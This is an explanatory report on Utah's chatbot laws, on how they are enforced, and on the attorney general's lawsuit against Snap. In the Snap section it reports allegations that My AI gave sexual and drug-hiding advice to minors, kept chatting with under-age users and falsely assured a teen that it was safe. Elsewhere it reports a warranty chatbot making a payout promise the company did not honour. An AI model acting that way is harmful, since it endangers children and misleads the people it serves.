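# Utah Attorney General Derek Brown and the enforcement of Utah's AI laws, including its mental health chatbot rules

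## Who enforces Utah's AI laws, and what is the attorney general's part?

The Division of Consumer Protection, part of Utah's Department of Commerce, enforces the state's two main statutes on consumer-facing AI, and the attorney general is the Division's lawyer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 149 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is AI when a customer asks. HB 452, a 2025 law, adds rules for mental health chatbots. Both belong to Utah's consumer protection law, which also includes statutes on fitness-center contracts and ticket websites that the Division enforces.

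Derek Brown, a Republican, won the statewide election in November 2024 and has been attorney general since January 2025. His office's work goes far beyond consumer law. The case highlights in the Utah Attorney General's *2025 Impact* include prosecutions for murder and Medicaid fraud and a Supreme Court win against the Environmental Protection Agency.

### The Division and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

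A director, not Brown, runs the Division. The head of the Department of Commerce appoints the director with the governor's approval, and the director serves at the governor's pleasure. The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (SB 38, 2026) contains these terms and restated the Division's powers from May 6, 2026. The director may write rules, investigate, issue subpoenas, order a business to stop, and take it to an administrative hearing or to court. These powers cover more than thirty statutes, and the Utah Division of Consumer Protection lists both AI laws among them.

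The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the Utah Legislature (2024) created in SB 149, is in the same department but has a different job. KSL's *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, described the office's work at a summit in October 2026. It develops policy on emerging issues and runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can pilot a product under temporarily relaxed rules.

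The sandbox works by contract. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or HB 320, a company can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets it use an AI system that a state law or rule would otherwise prevent it from using. The agreement can lower civil fines or give the company time to fix a fault before any penalty. A "joint interpretation agreement" only clarifies how an existing law applies to the system. Either kind lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time. The Office audits the company during the agreement and can end it at any time, for any reason. The Office cannot fine anyone, but it affects enforcement indirectly, because a company with a mitigation agreement may face smaller penalties than its competitors would for the same conduct.

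### What the Policy Act requires

SB 149 became law on March 13, 2024 and took effect on May 1, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Enacts Consumer Disclosure Requirements for Businesses Using Bots and Generative AI* (2024). Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in connection with any law the Division enforced had to disclose the AI clearly and conspicuously if the person asked. The law set stricter terms for regulated occupations, which are those that fall under the Department of Commerce and require a state license or certification. Anyone providing these services had to disclose the AI at the start of the exchange, whatever the subject and whether or not the client asked.

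The legislature narrowed this a year later. SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), replaced the 2024 section with a new chapter on May 7, 2025. That chapter is now Chapter 77 of the code's Title 13, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data, is designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer by text, audio or visual communication, and generates unscripted, human-like output with limited or no human oversight. The legislature added the simulated conversation requirement in 2025. The definition excludes a bot that picks from canned replies and, it seems, software that drafts advertising copy for a company's own staff.

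The duty to disclose AI to a customer now rests on a "supplier", who must do so only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Under the definition that Utah LexGraph's *Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act* reproduces, a supplier is a seller, lessor, broker or other person who regularly engages in consumer transactions, whether or not they deal with the consumer directly. Asking "Are you a real person?" would count as a clear request, but saying "You sound like a robot" probably would not.

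For regulated occupations, the duty to disclose AI use without being asked now applies only in "high-risk" interactions. An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or if the AI gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, for instance about money, law, medicine or mental health. Either is enough under the code, although *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) joins them with "and", which implies that both are required. The Division can add other applications by rule. A physician whose intake bot collects symptoms must disclose the bot in writing before the chat begins, but probably need not disclose one that only reschedules appointments.

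Chapter 77 requires individuals who provide services in a regulated occupation to disclose their use of AI up front. On its face, a general-purpose chatbot with no licensed professional behind it only has to disclose truthfully that it is AI when a customer asks. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* described a wider duty, under which any chatbot that gives legal, financial or medical advice must identify itself up front.

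Chapter 77 also contains a safe harbor, which protects a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules regardless of what the user asked. To qualify, the AI must clearly and conspicuously identify itself as generative AI, as an AI assistant or as not human. It must do so both at the outset of the interaction and throughout it, although Gluck presents these as alternatives. A company that relies on one opening banner is therefore taking a risk. The Division, in consultation with the Office, may make rules on which forms of disclosure are good enough.

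The safe harbor covers only disclosure, and a properly labeled bot can still mislead a customer. Under the Act, no one accused of violating a statute the Division enforces can argue in defense that generative AI made the statement, did the act or helped with it. The legislature kept this rule intact when it narrowed the rest. Katie Hass, the Division's director, told KSL that "'The chatbot did it,' is not going to be an excuse". KSL reported on a homeowner whose warranty company promised him a $3,000 payout by message and then failed to pay. The promise had come from a chatbot that the company had been running for about a week. The homeowner got a check after KSL's reporter stepped in.

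### The 2027 repeal date and the 2026 session

SB 149 was originally set to expire on May 1, 2025. SB 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved the date to July 1, 2027, and SB 226 contains the same change. The repeal clause, in the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), lists only Chapter 72, which is titled "Artificial Intelligence Policy Act" and contains the provisions for the Office and its sandbox. It does not list Chapter 77, which contains the disclosure rules, though summaries tend to treat the 2027 date as the end of the whole Act. If the legislature does nothing, the Office will end in July 2027 and the disclosure rules will remain, with two of their definitions referring to a repealed chapter.

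The 2026 session did not change the date. HB 320 revised the Office's sandbox, but the Utah Legislature's file for that bill still lists July 1, 2027 as the end date for the Office's sections. SB 38 corrected cross-references in two sections of Chapter 77 and added the chapter to the list of laws that the Division enforces. The addition matters somewhat in practice because the Division can issue citations only under listed chapters. Until May 2026, it arguably had to use the general consumer statute to act on a disclosure violation. The sections on disclosure, safe harbor and enforcement remain as the legislature wrote them in 2025. The governor signed another AI bill, HB 276, in March 2026 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Modifications*, 2026), but it did not amend Chapter 77.

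### What Brown can start alone

Under section 13-77-105, the Division "shall administer and enforce" the chapter. Its director may impose an administrative fine, which is a penalty an agency sets without first going to court, and the Division may also sue. The attorney general "shall" give the Division legal advice and act as its counsel, but only the Division has the power to begin a case under this section.

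If a chatbot fails to identify itself, Brown cannot open an investigation, issue a citation, fine the company or sue in his own name under this chapter. He can advise the Division that it has a strong case, but its director, whom he neither appoints nor supervises, makes the decision. Once the Division decides to sue, his office handles the litigation. The word "shall" suggests that he cannot refuse, although the section has no provision for a disagreement between him and the Division over whether a case is worth bringing.

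The subsection on the civil penalty for disobeying an earlier order looks like an exception. In 2024 the Utah Legislature allowed that penalty in a civil action "brought by the attorney general on behalf of the division". Under the 2025 version, the attorney general "may impose" it. Read literally, this would let one side's lawyer set the other side's penalty. It more likely means that he may ask the court for it. On either reading, he first needs a civil action on the Division's behalf.

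SB 38 supports the same conclusion. According to its summary, one of the bill's purposes is to remove references to the attorney general's enforcement powers in relation to the Division.

Brown keeps whatever powers he has from other sources, since section 13-77-106 preserves every other remedy under state and federal law. His office prosecutes internet crimes against children, for example, and would not need Chapter 77 to pursue an offender who used AI.

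Section 13-77-105 also makes every violation of the chapter a violation of the Consumer Sales Practices Act, Utah's general law against deceptive and unconscionable business conduct. This gives the Division a second set of remedies. It does not let Brown bypass the Division, because the relevant section of that Act, as SB 38 restates it, also provides for actions by the Division.

### One complaint, from report to penalty

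Suppose a furniture retailer runs a sales chatbot called Maya on its website. A customer in Provo types "Am I talking to a real person?" and Maya answers yes. The customer then pays $600 for a protection plan that Maya wrongly says covers damage by pets. Chapter 77 and SB 38 set out the procedure for such a case.

Customers file complaints on the Division's website. Complaints are protected records, but the Division may make one public if it leads to public enforcement action or is one of at least ten about similar conduct by the same business within 12 months. The Division may not publicly name a company under investigation unless the company consents or the name comes out in an enforcement proceeding.

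The director can now investigate. The Division can subpoena Maya's chat logs, conduct an audit and compel sworn answers to written questions. It can do this even if the retailer is based in another state, because a Utah resident's internet connection to the retailer's site can be enough to give the Division jurisdiction. The Division may close the investigation in return for the retailer's written assurance that it will comply, and may require refunds as a condition. Although the assurance is not evidence that the retailer broke the law, a later breach of it is evidence of a violation.

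If no such deal is reached and the Division has reasonable cause to believe that the retailer broke the law, it may issue a citation that identifies the violation and the provision concerned. The retailer has 20 calendar days to request a review. If it doesn't, the citation becomes final. If it does, a presiding officer decides whether there is "substantial evidence" of a violation, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence SB 38 requires for emergency price controls. Once the citation is final, the director may impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 for each violation, without a judge having been involved at any stage.

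Administrative fines go into a state fund, not to the customer. The fund pays for consumer education, staff training, and the Division's own investigations and lawsuits.

If the retailer refused to return her $600, the Division would have to go to court to recover it, with Brown's office as its counsel. Chapter 77 doesn't require the Division to issue a citation first. The Division has five years from the violation to file a civil action and ten to file an administrative one. The court may declare the conduct unlawful, issue an injunction against it, and impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. It may also order the retailer to give up money it received through the violation, known as disgorgement, and direct that money to the injured customer. If the Division wins, the court must also award it attorney fees, court costs and investigative fees.

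The link to the Consumer Sales Practices Act adds restitution for customers' actual damages and may also add a larger fine. SB 38 sets no maximum for court fines under that Act, but it lists factors to weigh, including whether the supplier deceived knowingly, whether it cooperated, its past violations and whether the victim was a vulnerable adult. It is uncertain whether a judge would apply that uncapped fine to a breach of Chapter 77, which has its own $2,500 limit. The retailer's lawyers would surely argue that the specific limit controls.

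How much could Maya cost the retailer? Say that the logs show 3,000 conversations, and that in 400 of them a customer clearly asked whether Maya was human and got a false answer or none. The other 2,600 involve no breach of the disclosure duty, because nobody asked. (Had Maya been collecting health data for a physician's practice, the physician would have owed a disclosure in all 3,000.) The maximum then depends on what counts as one violation:

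| Unit of counting | Violations | Maximum fine at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation in which a customer asked | 400 | $1,000,000 |
| Each question, if 60 of those customers asked twice | 460 | $1,150,000 |
| The retailer's practice as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |

Chapter 77 does not define "violation", so the text leaves open whether to count violations by customer or by practice. Its wording favors counting by customer, because the supplier must make the disclosure "to the individual" and the duty arises when "the individual asks". The retailer could answer that courts have the power to declare "an act or practice" unlawful, and that it had only one practice. That argument seems weaker, but if it succeeded, the maximum penalty would be 400 times smaller. The director or the court may in any case choose a figure far below the maximum.

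Violating an administrative or court order under the chapter carries a higher civil penalty, up to $5,000 per violation. If a court orders the retailer to fix Maya, and another 40 customers then get the same false answer, the penalty could reach $200,000, again counting each customer as a violation. Intentionally violating a final cease and desist order from the Division is a third-degree felony.

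### Cases under the Act so far

No enforcement action under the Policy Act had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026, and the Utah Attorney General's highlights for 2025 include none. The most similar item in those highlights is the June 2025 lawsuit against Snap, which includes claims about the company's My AI chatbot.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it does not draw on the Division's own records of citations and fines. A company that paid a $2,500 fine might never have made the news. Still, a large court case would have been hard to miss. The safe harbor is one plausible reason there has been none, since a business can comply by keeping a short label on the screen.

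In October 2026, at least eight other states, including Utah's neighbors Arizona and Idaho, sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, without relying on a disclosure statute of this kind. They alleged that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Utah is not among the eight states named in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

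## What must a mental health chatbot do in Utah, and what happens if it does not?

Under HB 452, in force since May 7, 2025, the supplier of a mental health chatbot may not pass on what Utah users tell the bot or use their words to target advertising. The bot must also tell users at set times that it is AI. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500. A supplier that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense against a charge of practicing therapy without a license, but not against these fines.

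KUER (2025) reported that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made AI in mental health treatment its first priority and pushed for the state to regulate mental health chatbots.

### Which products count

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), Chapter 72a of Title 13, sets two conditions for a product to count as a mental health chatbot. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person must believe, that the product can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions. The definition excludes products that only play scripted material, such as guided meditations, and those that only match people with a human therapist.

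An app marketed as help for anxiety that generates its own replies clearly qualifies as a mental health chatbot. It would stop qualifying if its maker replaced those replies with recorded breathing exercises.

It is harder to say whether HB 452 covers a general assistant. Suppose a student in Logan talks to one every night about panic attacks. The conversations resemble therapy, but the maker advertises help with homework and email, so coverage depends only on whether a reasonable person would believe the bot "can" help a user manage a condition. Read literally, that test could cover most capable assistants. A court would more likely judge the product as a whole, because the definition describes a technology and not one user's habits. General assistants are therefore probably outside HB 452, though a disclaimer in the terms of service would not settle the matter.

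A companion chatbot, which simulates a relationship or expresses feelings, is probably outside the rules too, as long as its supplier markets it for companionship rather than mental health care. Deseret News (2026) reported that many chatbots advertise romantic relationships or mental health support, and those that advertise mental health support are likely to meet the second condition.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot* page describes the second condition more broadly than the statute does, though the statute controls. The page refers to a belief that the bot is designed to "diagnose, treat, or otherwise improve a user's mental health", which could include a companion app that promises to make people less lonely.

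HB 452's limits on data and advertising do not apply to products outside the definition of a mental health chatbot. Chapter 77 still requires these products to disclose that they are AI when a customer clearly asks, but Utah's AI statutes require little else of them.

### What the supplier may do with users' data

A supplier may not sell a Utah user's messages or "individually identifiable health information" to any third party, or share them with one. A Utah user is anyone located in the state while using the bot, so the ban protects a visitor from Texas but not a Salt Lake City resident using the bot on a trip to Denver. The statute defines the health information as any information that relates to a person's physical or mental health. The definition does not require that the information identify anyone, so removing names from the data may not make it legal to sell.

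There are three exceptions. The supplier may give health information to a health care provider who requests it, if the user consents. It may give health information to the user's health plan if the user asks. It may also share information that a contractor needs to keep the bot working, if both companies follow the federal health privacy rules that bind hospitals and their vendors.

All three exceptions cover only health information. This is a problem for an app that runs on another company's AI model, because every message goes to that company. Read literally, the law lets the app send this contractor a message about panic attacks, which is health information, but not a message about football. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably read the contractor exception to cover both.

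The ban covers only sale and sharing. Nothing in it prevents a supplier from keeping the messages or training its own model on them.

### Advertising

A chatbot may advertise a specific product in a conversation only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or promotion agreement. The supplier also may not use what a user writes to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. For example, if a user writes that she has not slept for a week, the chatbot may show her a labeled mattress ad that every user sees that day, but it may not choose the ad because of what she wrote.

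The supplier may use her messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, such as a paid tier, but not to tailor how the ad is presented. The app could offer her the paid tier after she writes about a bad night, but it could not word the offer around her insomnia.

The bot may always recommend that a user seek therapy, even from a named professional. The statute sets no condition about payment for these recommendations, so it might protect a referral that the therapist paid for. If the bot concealed the payment, the Consumer Sales Practices Act could still apply.

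### The disclosure rule over one month

The bot must clearly and conspicuously disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user can reach its features. It must do so again at the start of an interaction if the user has not used it in the previous seven days, and any time the user asks or "otherwise prompts" it about whether AI is involved. Here is March for a user in Ogden who downloads a therapy app on the first of the month and uses it six times:

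| Date | What the user does | Must the bot disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Opens the app for the first time | Yes, before any feature works |
| March 4 | Chats about work | No |
| March 9 | Types "You sound like a robot" | Probably, as a prompt about AI |
| March 20 | Returns after 11 days | Yes, at the start |
| March 27 | Returns after exactly seven days | Unclear, so a careful supplier would |
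| March 31 | Chats about sleep | No |

The Policy Act requires a clear and unambiguous request, and the March 9 remark probably would not qualify, but HB 452 has no such requirement. The Policy Act's safe harbor also does not protect the supplier here.

Someone who used the app every day in March and never asked would get only one notice, on March 1. Under the seven-day rule, occasional users therefore get more reminders than the heaviest users, who may be the most attached to the bot.

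### The filed policy and the defense it supports

A supplier whose bot talks like a therapist could also face another kind of case, because the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* prohibits practicing a licensed profession without a license. Liability is generally strict in cases the Division of Professional Licensing brings, so the agency does not have to prove intent or carelessness.

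HB 452 gives suppliers an affirmative defense, which lets an accused supplier escape liability by proving certain facts. Under the enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the supplier must show that it created, maintained and implemented a written policy, filed it with the Division of Professional Licensing, kept certain records, and was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The Division of Professional Licensing and the Division of Consumer Protection are separate agencies within the Department of Commerce.

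The policy must state the bot's intended purposes, abilities and limitations. It must also describe 15 procedures, which fall into five groups:

- **Development:** Licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the bot, and the supplier builds and monitors it in line with clinical best practices.
- **Testing:** Before release and regularly afterward, the supplier tests that the bot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. It also ensures regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy.
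- **Harm:** The supplier identifies foreseeable bad outcomes, lets users report harmful interactions, assesses and responds to risks, details its preventive steps, and responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm.
- **Treatment of users:** Users get instructions for safe use and understand that they are dealing with AI, what it is for and what it cannot do. The supplier guards against discrimination and puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics or profit.
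- **Compliance:** The supplier follows federal health privacy and security rules and HB 452's own duties.

The testing standard looks like the hardest to meet. The statute provides no measure of the risk in ordinary therapy, so each supplier has to choose a benchmark and be ready to defend it.

The records must describe the bot's foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt) and training data, compliance with federal health privacy rules, and how the supplier collects and shares user data. They must also cover the supplier's continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety. The supplier keeps these records but does not have to file them.

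Filing a chatbot policy is voluntary and costs $400, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026). The supplier must certify when it files that its product meets the legal definition of a mental health chatbot, so the maker of a general assistant cannot file as a precaution without conceding that HB 452's duties apply to it. The form is a public record, except for information restricted by other laws, so a journalist or competitor may be able to read a filed policy.

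The statute allows suppliers to file policy revisions, but the form requires them to do so promptly. Filing revisions is prudent either way, because the defense depends on following the filed policy. The licensing agency denies incomplete applications, but the statute does not require it to approve a policy's substance, so a supplier might not learn that its policy was inadequate until a later case.

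The defense applies only in civil or administrative actions for unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the licensing law. It does not cover breaches of HB 452's rules on data, advertising or disclosure. It also does not protect against a case under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, a criminal charge or a lawsuit by the family of a user who died. Because the filed policy must ensure compliance with HB 452, a supplier that sells users' messages would probably lose the defense as well as facing a fine.

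### Penalties, and a smaller part for the attorney general

The Division of Consumer Protection enforces HB 452 through its usual process, which starts with a complaint and can lead to a citation or lawsuit. As under the Policy Act, fines are up to $2,500 per violation and up to $5,000 for each breach of an order. If an app shared the messages of 200 Utah users with an advertiser, and each user counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $500,000.

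Unlike a breach of the Policy Act, a breach of HB 452 is not automatically a violation of the Consumer Sales Practices Act. To get restitution under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, the Division would have to prove separately that the supplier violated it.

The 2025 version of section 13-72a-204 required Brown to give the Division legal advice "upon request" and to act as its counsel. It also allowed him to sue on the Division's behalf to collect a civil penalty. The Policy Act omits the words "upon request", so it requires him to advise the Division whether or not it asks.

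SB 38 then removed Brown from HB 452's enforcement section, effective May 6, 2026. It deleted his advisory role, his role as counsel and his power to bring collection suits, but left the Policy Act's clause in place. Brown may still be the Division's lawyer in chatbot cases. SB 38's summary also lists a provision on when the attorney general must advise the Division and act as its counsel, which suggests that the legislature was consolidating his duties. The loss of the collection suits matters little, since the Division can seek the penalties itself.

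As of December 5, 2026, there was no known enforcement action under HB 452. The licensing agency's page on the scheme named no supplier that had filed a policy, but the page does not include a list of filers. As with the Policy Act, this is weak evidence of inactivity.

### The bill on companion chatbots

HB 438 would have created separate rules for companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, told News From The States that these chatbots are designed "to replace relationships". The bill's January 2026 draft, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required suppliers to adopt safety protocols, allow independent evaluation of them and report publicly on the results.

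The bill passed the House by 68 to 1 on February 20 and failed in the Senate by 12 to 15 on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. On the day of the Senate vote, two senators proposed competing versions, neither of which required independent evaluation. Senator John D. Johnson proposed the fourth substitute, and Senator Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader, proposed the fifth about six hours later.

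| | Fourth substitute | Fifth substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Administrative fine | None | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Court penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Penalty for breaching an order | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 |
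| Reminder to minors that the bot is AI | Every hour | Every three hours |
| Controls for parents | None required | Time limits, data settings and an off switch |

The fourth substitute would have let Brown sue a chatbot company himself, a power that neither of Utah's AI laws gives him. It would have required the governor's office to refer every violation it found to him, but it did not require a referral before he could sue. The fifth substitute's enforcement section does not mention him. The tracker lists the fifth as the current version, so the Senate probably voted on that one.

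The versions also covered different bots. A general assistant might remember earlier chats and greet a user with "I was thinking about you. How did the interview go?" The fourth substitute would probably have covered this assistant because it simulates a relationship and asks a social question that no task requires. The fifth covered only bots that present themselves as primarily useful for companionship, so it would have excluded this assistant.

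### Is the present law too narrow?

In arguing for wider coverage, Fiefia told Deseret News that he had met several parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and one whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. He urged action before another tragedy.

HB 452 would do little in such a case, even if the bot met its definition. Telling a teenager that a bot is AI may not weaken the teenager's attachment to it, and the law addresses crisis protocols only in a policy that suppliers can choose to file. Both March versions of HB 438 would have required companion chatbots to refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services, a duty that HB 452 does not impose even on therapy apps.

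There is a reasonable case for starting with a narrow law. Regulators can measure a therapy bot against the professional standards for licensed human therapists, but they have no similar benchmark for simulated friendship. Defining companion bots by the feelings they express can also cover ordinary assistants. In addition, the state's AI office set out to encourage innovation as well as protect the public. Utah is already more permissive than neighboring Nevada, which forbids AI systems from providing mental health care and sets fines of up to $15,000, according to a comparison by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

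HB 452's narrow scope is hardest to justify for its data rules. A message about suicidal thoughts is just as sensitive when someone types it into a general assistant, but the law's ban on selling it probably applies only to the therapy app. A supplier can also improve its chances of avoiding the ban by leaving mental health out of its marketing.

It is unclear whether such arguments decided the Senate vote. Cullimore had expected the Senate to support HB 438 because it focused on consumer protection, and the White House had objected that winter to a different Fiefia bill, HB 286. Brown has no known public position on HB 452 or HB 438, although one version of HB 438 would have given his office a new power to sue.

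## How has Brown used consumer protection against AI harms?

Brown's main AI case is a lawsuit against Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. None of the suit's claims rests on Utah's AI laws. His office and the Division of Consumer Protection filed it in state court in Salt Lake County on June 30, 2025. They accuse Snap of designing an addictive and dangerous app for children, and of releasing a chatbot, My AI, without enough testing and then misleading users about it. Brown has also signed joint letters to companies, started a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft, and joined a court filing about the sale of Character.AI users' chats.

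Utah was already using this strategy before Brown became attorney general, suing TikTok and Meta in October 2023 and TikTok again in June 2024. The Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* page justifies the approach on the grounds that consumer law applies online just as it does offline. The Snap suit was the state's fourth against a major social media company and the first since Brown took office. "This, of all the cases, this one really matters," he told Deseret News (2025), "because this is where kids are."

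### The three counts against Snap

The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* covers many features besides the chatbot, including disappearing messages and "Snapstreaks", which reward friends for continuous use. My AI appears in all three counts:

| Count | Law | What Utah alleges about My AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscionable practices | Consumer Sales Practices Act | Snap knew the risks and launched it anyway, without adequate testing or safeguards |
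| Deceptive practices | Consumer Sales Practices Act | Snap gave false assurances about its safety and did not properly disclose its data practices |
| Privacy violations | Consumer Privacy Act | Snap gave no proper notice of data sharing, no real way to opt out and no chance for parents to consent |

The Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue that handle large amounts of personal data. They must publish a clear privacy notice and let people opt out before processing sensitive data such as precise location. For a child known to be under 13, they must also follow the federal children's privacy law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) called the Snapchat lawsuit the first of its kind under the Act.

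Brown enforces the privacy count in the Snap case on his own authority. The Division can sue under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, but the attorney general enforces the Consumer Privacy Act, which Brown did after the Division referred Snap's conduct to him. He therefore has more power over what a chatbot's maker does with personal data than over a chatbot that hides that it is AI. In the second situation, he can act only as the Division's lawyer.

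Neither AI statute fits the alleged conduct well. The Policy Act requires disclosure when a customer asks, and Utah does not allege that My AI denied being a bot. HB 452 covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, while Snap markets My AI as a friend. The law also did not take effect until May 2025, two years after Snap launched the chatbot.

Utah wants an order to stop the violations and an accounting of Snap's revenue from Snapchat in the state, so that a court can make the company give up what it gained illegally. It also asks for restitution and damages "well in excess of" $300,000, civil penalties above the same amount, and its costs. Snap took in more than $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024, so the order and the accounting probably matter more to the company than those minimum sums. Six lawyers from Edelson, a private firm, and five from Brown's office are working on the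 case.

### My AI's testing and safety claims

My AI runs on OpenAI's technology. Snap first offered it to paying subscribers and then, in spring 2023, to everyone. The public version of Utah's complaint initially omitted most of the evidence from inside Snap, but in July 2025 the company agreed to release nearly all of it.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025) describes the newly public passages. Utah alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time and that some of its senior engineering managers called the quick launch "reckless". It also alleges that employees knew the chatbot made up answers. The full release gave access to 400,856 daily Snapchat users in Utah aged 13 to 24, whether or not they used the chatbot.

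In March 2023, two months before Snap opened My AI to all users, a Washington Post columnist tested the chatbot with accounts that listed ages of 13 and 15. My AI gave these accounts sexual advice and tips on hiding alcohol and drugs.

The Division ran its own tests and alleges that My AI gave inappropriate sexual advice to accounts registered to minors. It also alleges that My AI kept chatting with a user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, both below Snapchat's minimum age of 13.

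These findings matter for the deception count because Snap had told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it had programmed My AI to follow Snapchat's Community Guidelines, which prohibit sexual content, and to consider a user's age group. Utah alleges that internal discussions show otherwise and that Snap was not monitoring the chatbot's conversations for violations.

My AI also assured a 15-year-old's test account that it was safe. If that happened after the Policy Act took effect in May 2024, the Act's ban on blaming the AI could help the state, even though no count relies on it.

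Snap replied that it has added safety and privacy protections since the launch and continues to evaluate the chatbot, according to States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025). That reply addresses the Washington Post test better than it addresses some of the Division's work, because the Division found within the four months before the suit that a user could get past My AI's opening safety notice by restarting the app. But the Division did not date its test accounts' conversations, so Snap may argue that some of them involved an older version.

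The two sides also disagree about parental controls. Snap points out in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that parents can block My AI from responding to their child. Utah objects that a parent must first create a Snapchat account and that the teenager must agree to link the two, which few families do. Both accounts can be true, so a court would have to decide whether an option that few parents use makes up for turning the chatbot on by default for every child.

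### Location data and private chats

When a teenager who has let Snapchat use her location turns on "Ghost Mode", the app tells her that her friends can't see where she is, but Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, still can. Utah argues that she would reasonably assume that it can't, particularly since Snap presents the chatbot as a friend. According to the Tribune, My AI's underlying instructions stated that it still had the location of a user in Ghost Mode.

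Snap discloses this on its website, on a support page that Utah describes as unlinked. The company also notes that location sharing is off by default for users aged 13 to 17. That default protects teenagers who never change the setting, but not the girl in Provo, who turned sharing on and then tried to limit it.

Utah also alleges that Snap sends users' conversations with My AI to OpenAI and shares My AI data with Microsoft's advertising business, without naming either company in its privacy policy. The policy promises that Snap does not share "private communications" with service providers. Whether Snap broke that promise depends largely on whether a chat with My AI counts as a private communication. A teenager confiding in the chatbot would probably think so. Snap could answer that the promise covers messages between people, and that a user who writes to an AI feature is writing to Snap.

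Snap may also argue against the privacy count that its policy covers OpenAI and Microsoft by disclosing that it shares data with service providers and business partners. The Consumer Privacy Act requires a notice to list the categories of third parties that receive data, and does not mention naming each one. The data claims still look easier to prove than the claim that Snap designed the app to addict children, because a judge can compare Snap's notices with its practices without deciding what caused a teenager's depression.

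### Snap's constitutional defense

Snap mainly argues that Utah is using a lawsuit to impose rules that a federal court has already blocked. In 2024 the legislature passed the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, which required platforms to identify minors with at least 95% accuracy and apply special rules to their accounts. A federal judge suspended the law that year because it probably violated the First Amendment. Snap contends that Brown wants to impose the same age checks through the lawsuit, and its lawyers cite a January 2025 interview in which he said he wanted to "ratchet up" the social media suits.

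The company also relies on Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It argues that decisions about who can use Snapchat and what they see there are publishing decisions, and that Utah cannot avoid Section 230 by relabeling its claims as deception or failure to warn.

These defenses are stronger against some parts of the case than others. The objection has some force against an order to redesign disappearing messages or the recommendation algorithm, because that would affect how Snap's users communicate. It is weaker against the deception count, since Snap could comply by correcting its statements. Section 230 also seems a poor fit for My AI, whose replies come from Snap's own product, not another user.

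### The rulings in federal and state court

Snap made its constitutional argument in federal court before Utah had filed anything. Brown's office had written to the company on May 22, 2025 about its privacy practices, because the Consumer Privacy Act requires 30 days' notice before the attorney general sues. On June 19, Snap sued Brown and Katie Hass, the Division's director, to stop the case. On June 20, the last day of the notice period, it asked the court to issue an emergency order without hearing from Brown and Hass.

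Judge Jill Parrish of the US District Court for the District of Utah denied Snap's motion on June 23. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she called the emergency "entirely self-created" because Snap could have come to court a month earlier. She found that the ruling on the 2024 social media law did not help Snap much, since it concerned a different statute. She also found that having to defend a lawsuit would not cause irreparable harm, because state courts must enforce federal constitutional rights too. Utah filed its case a week later.

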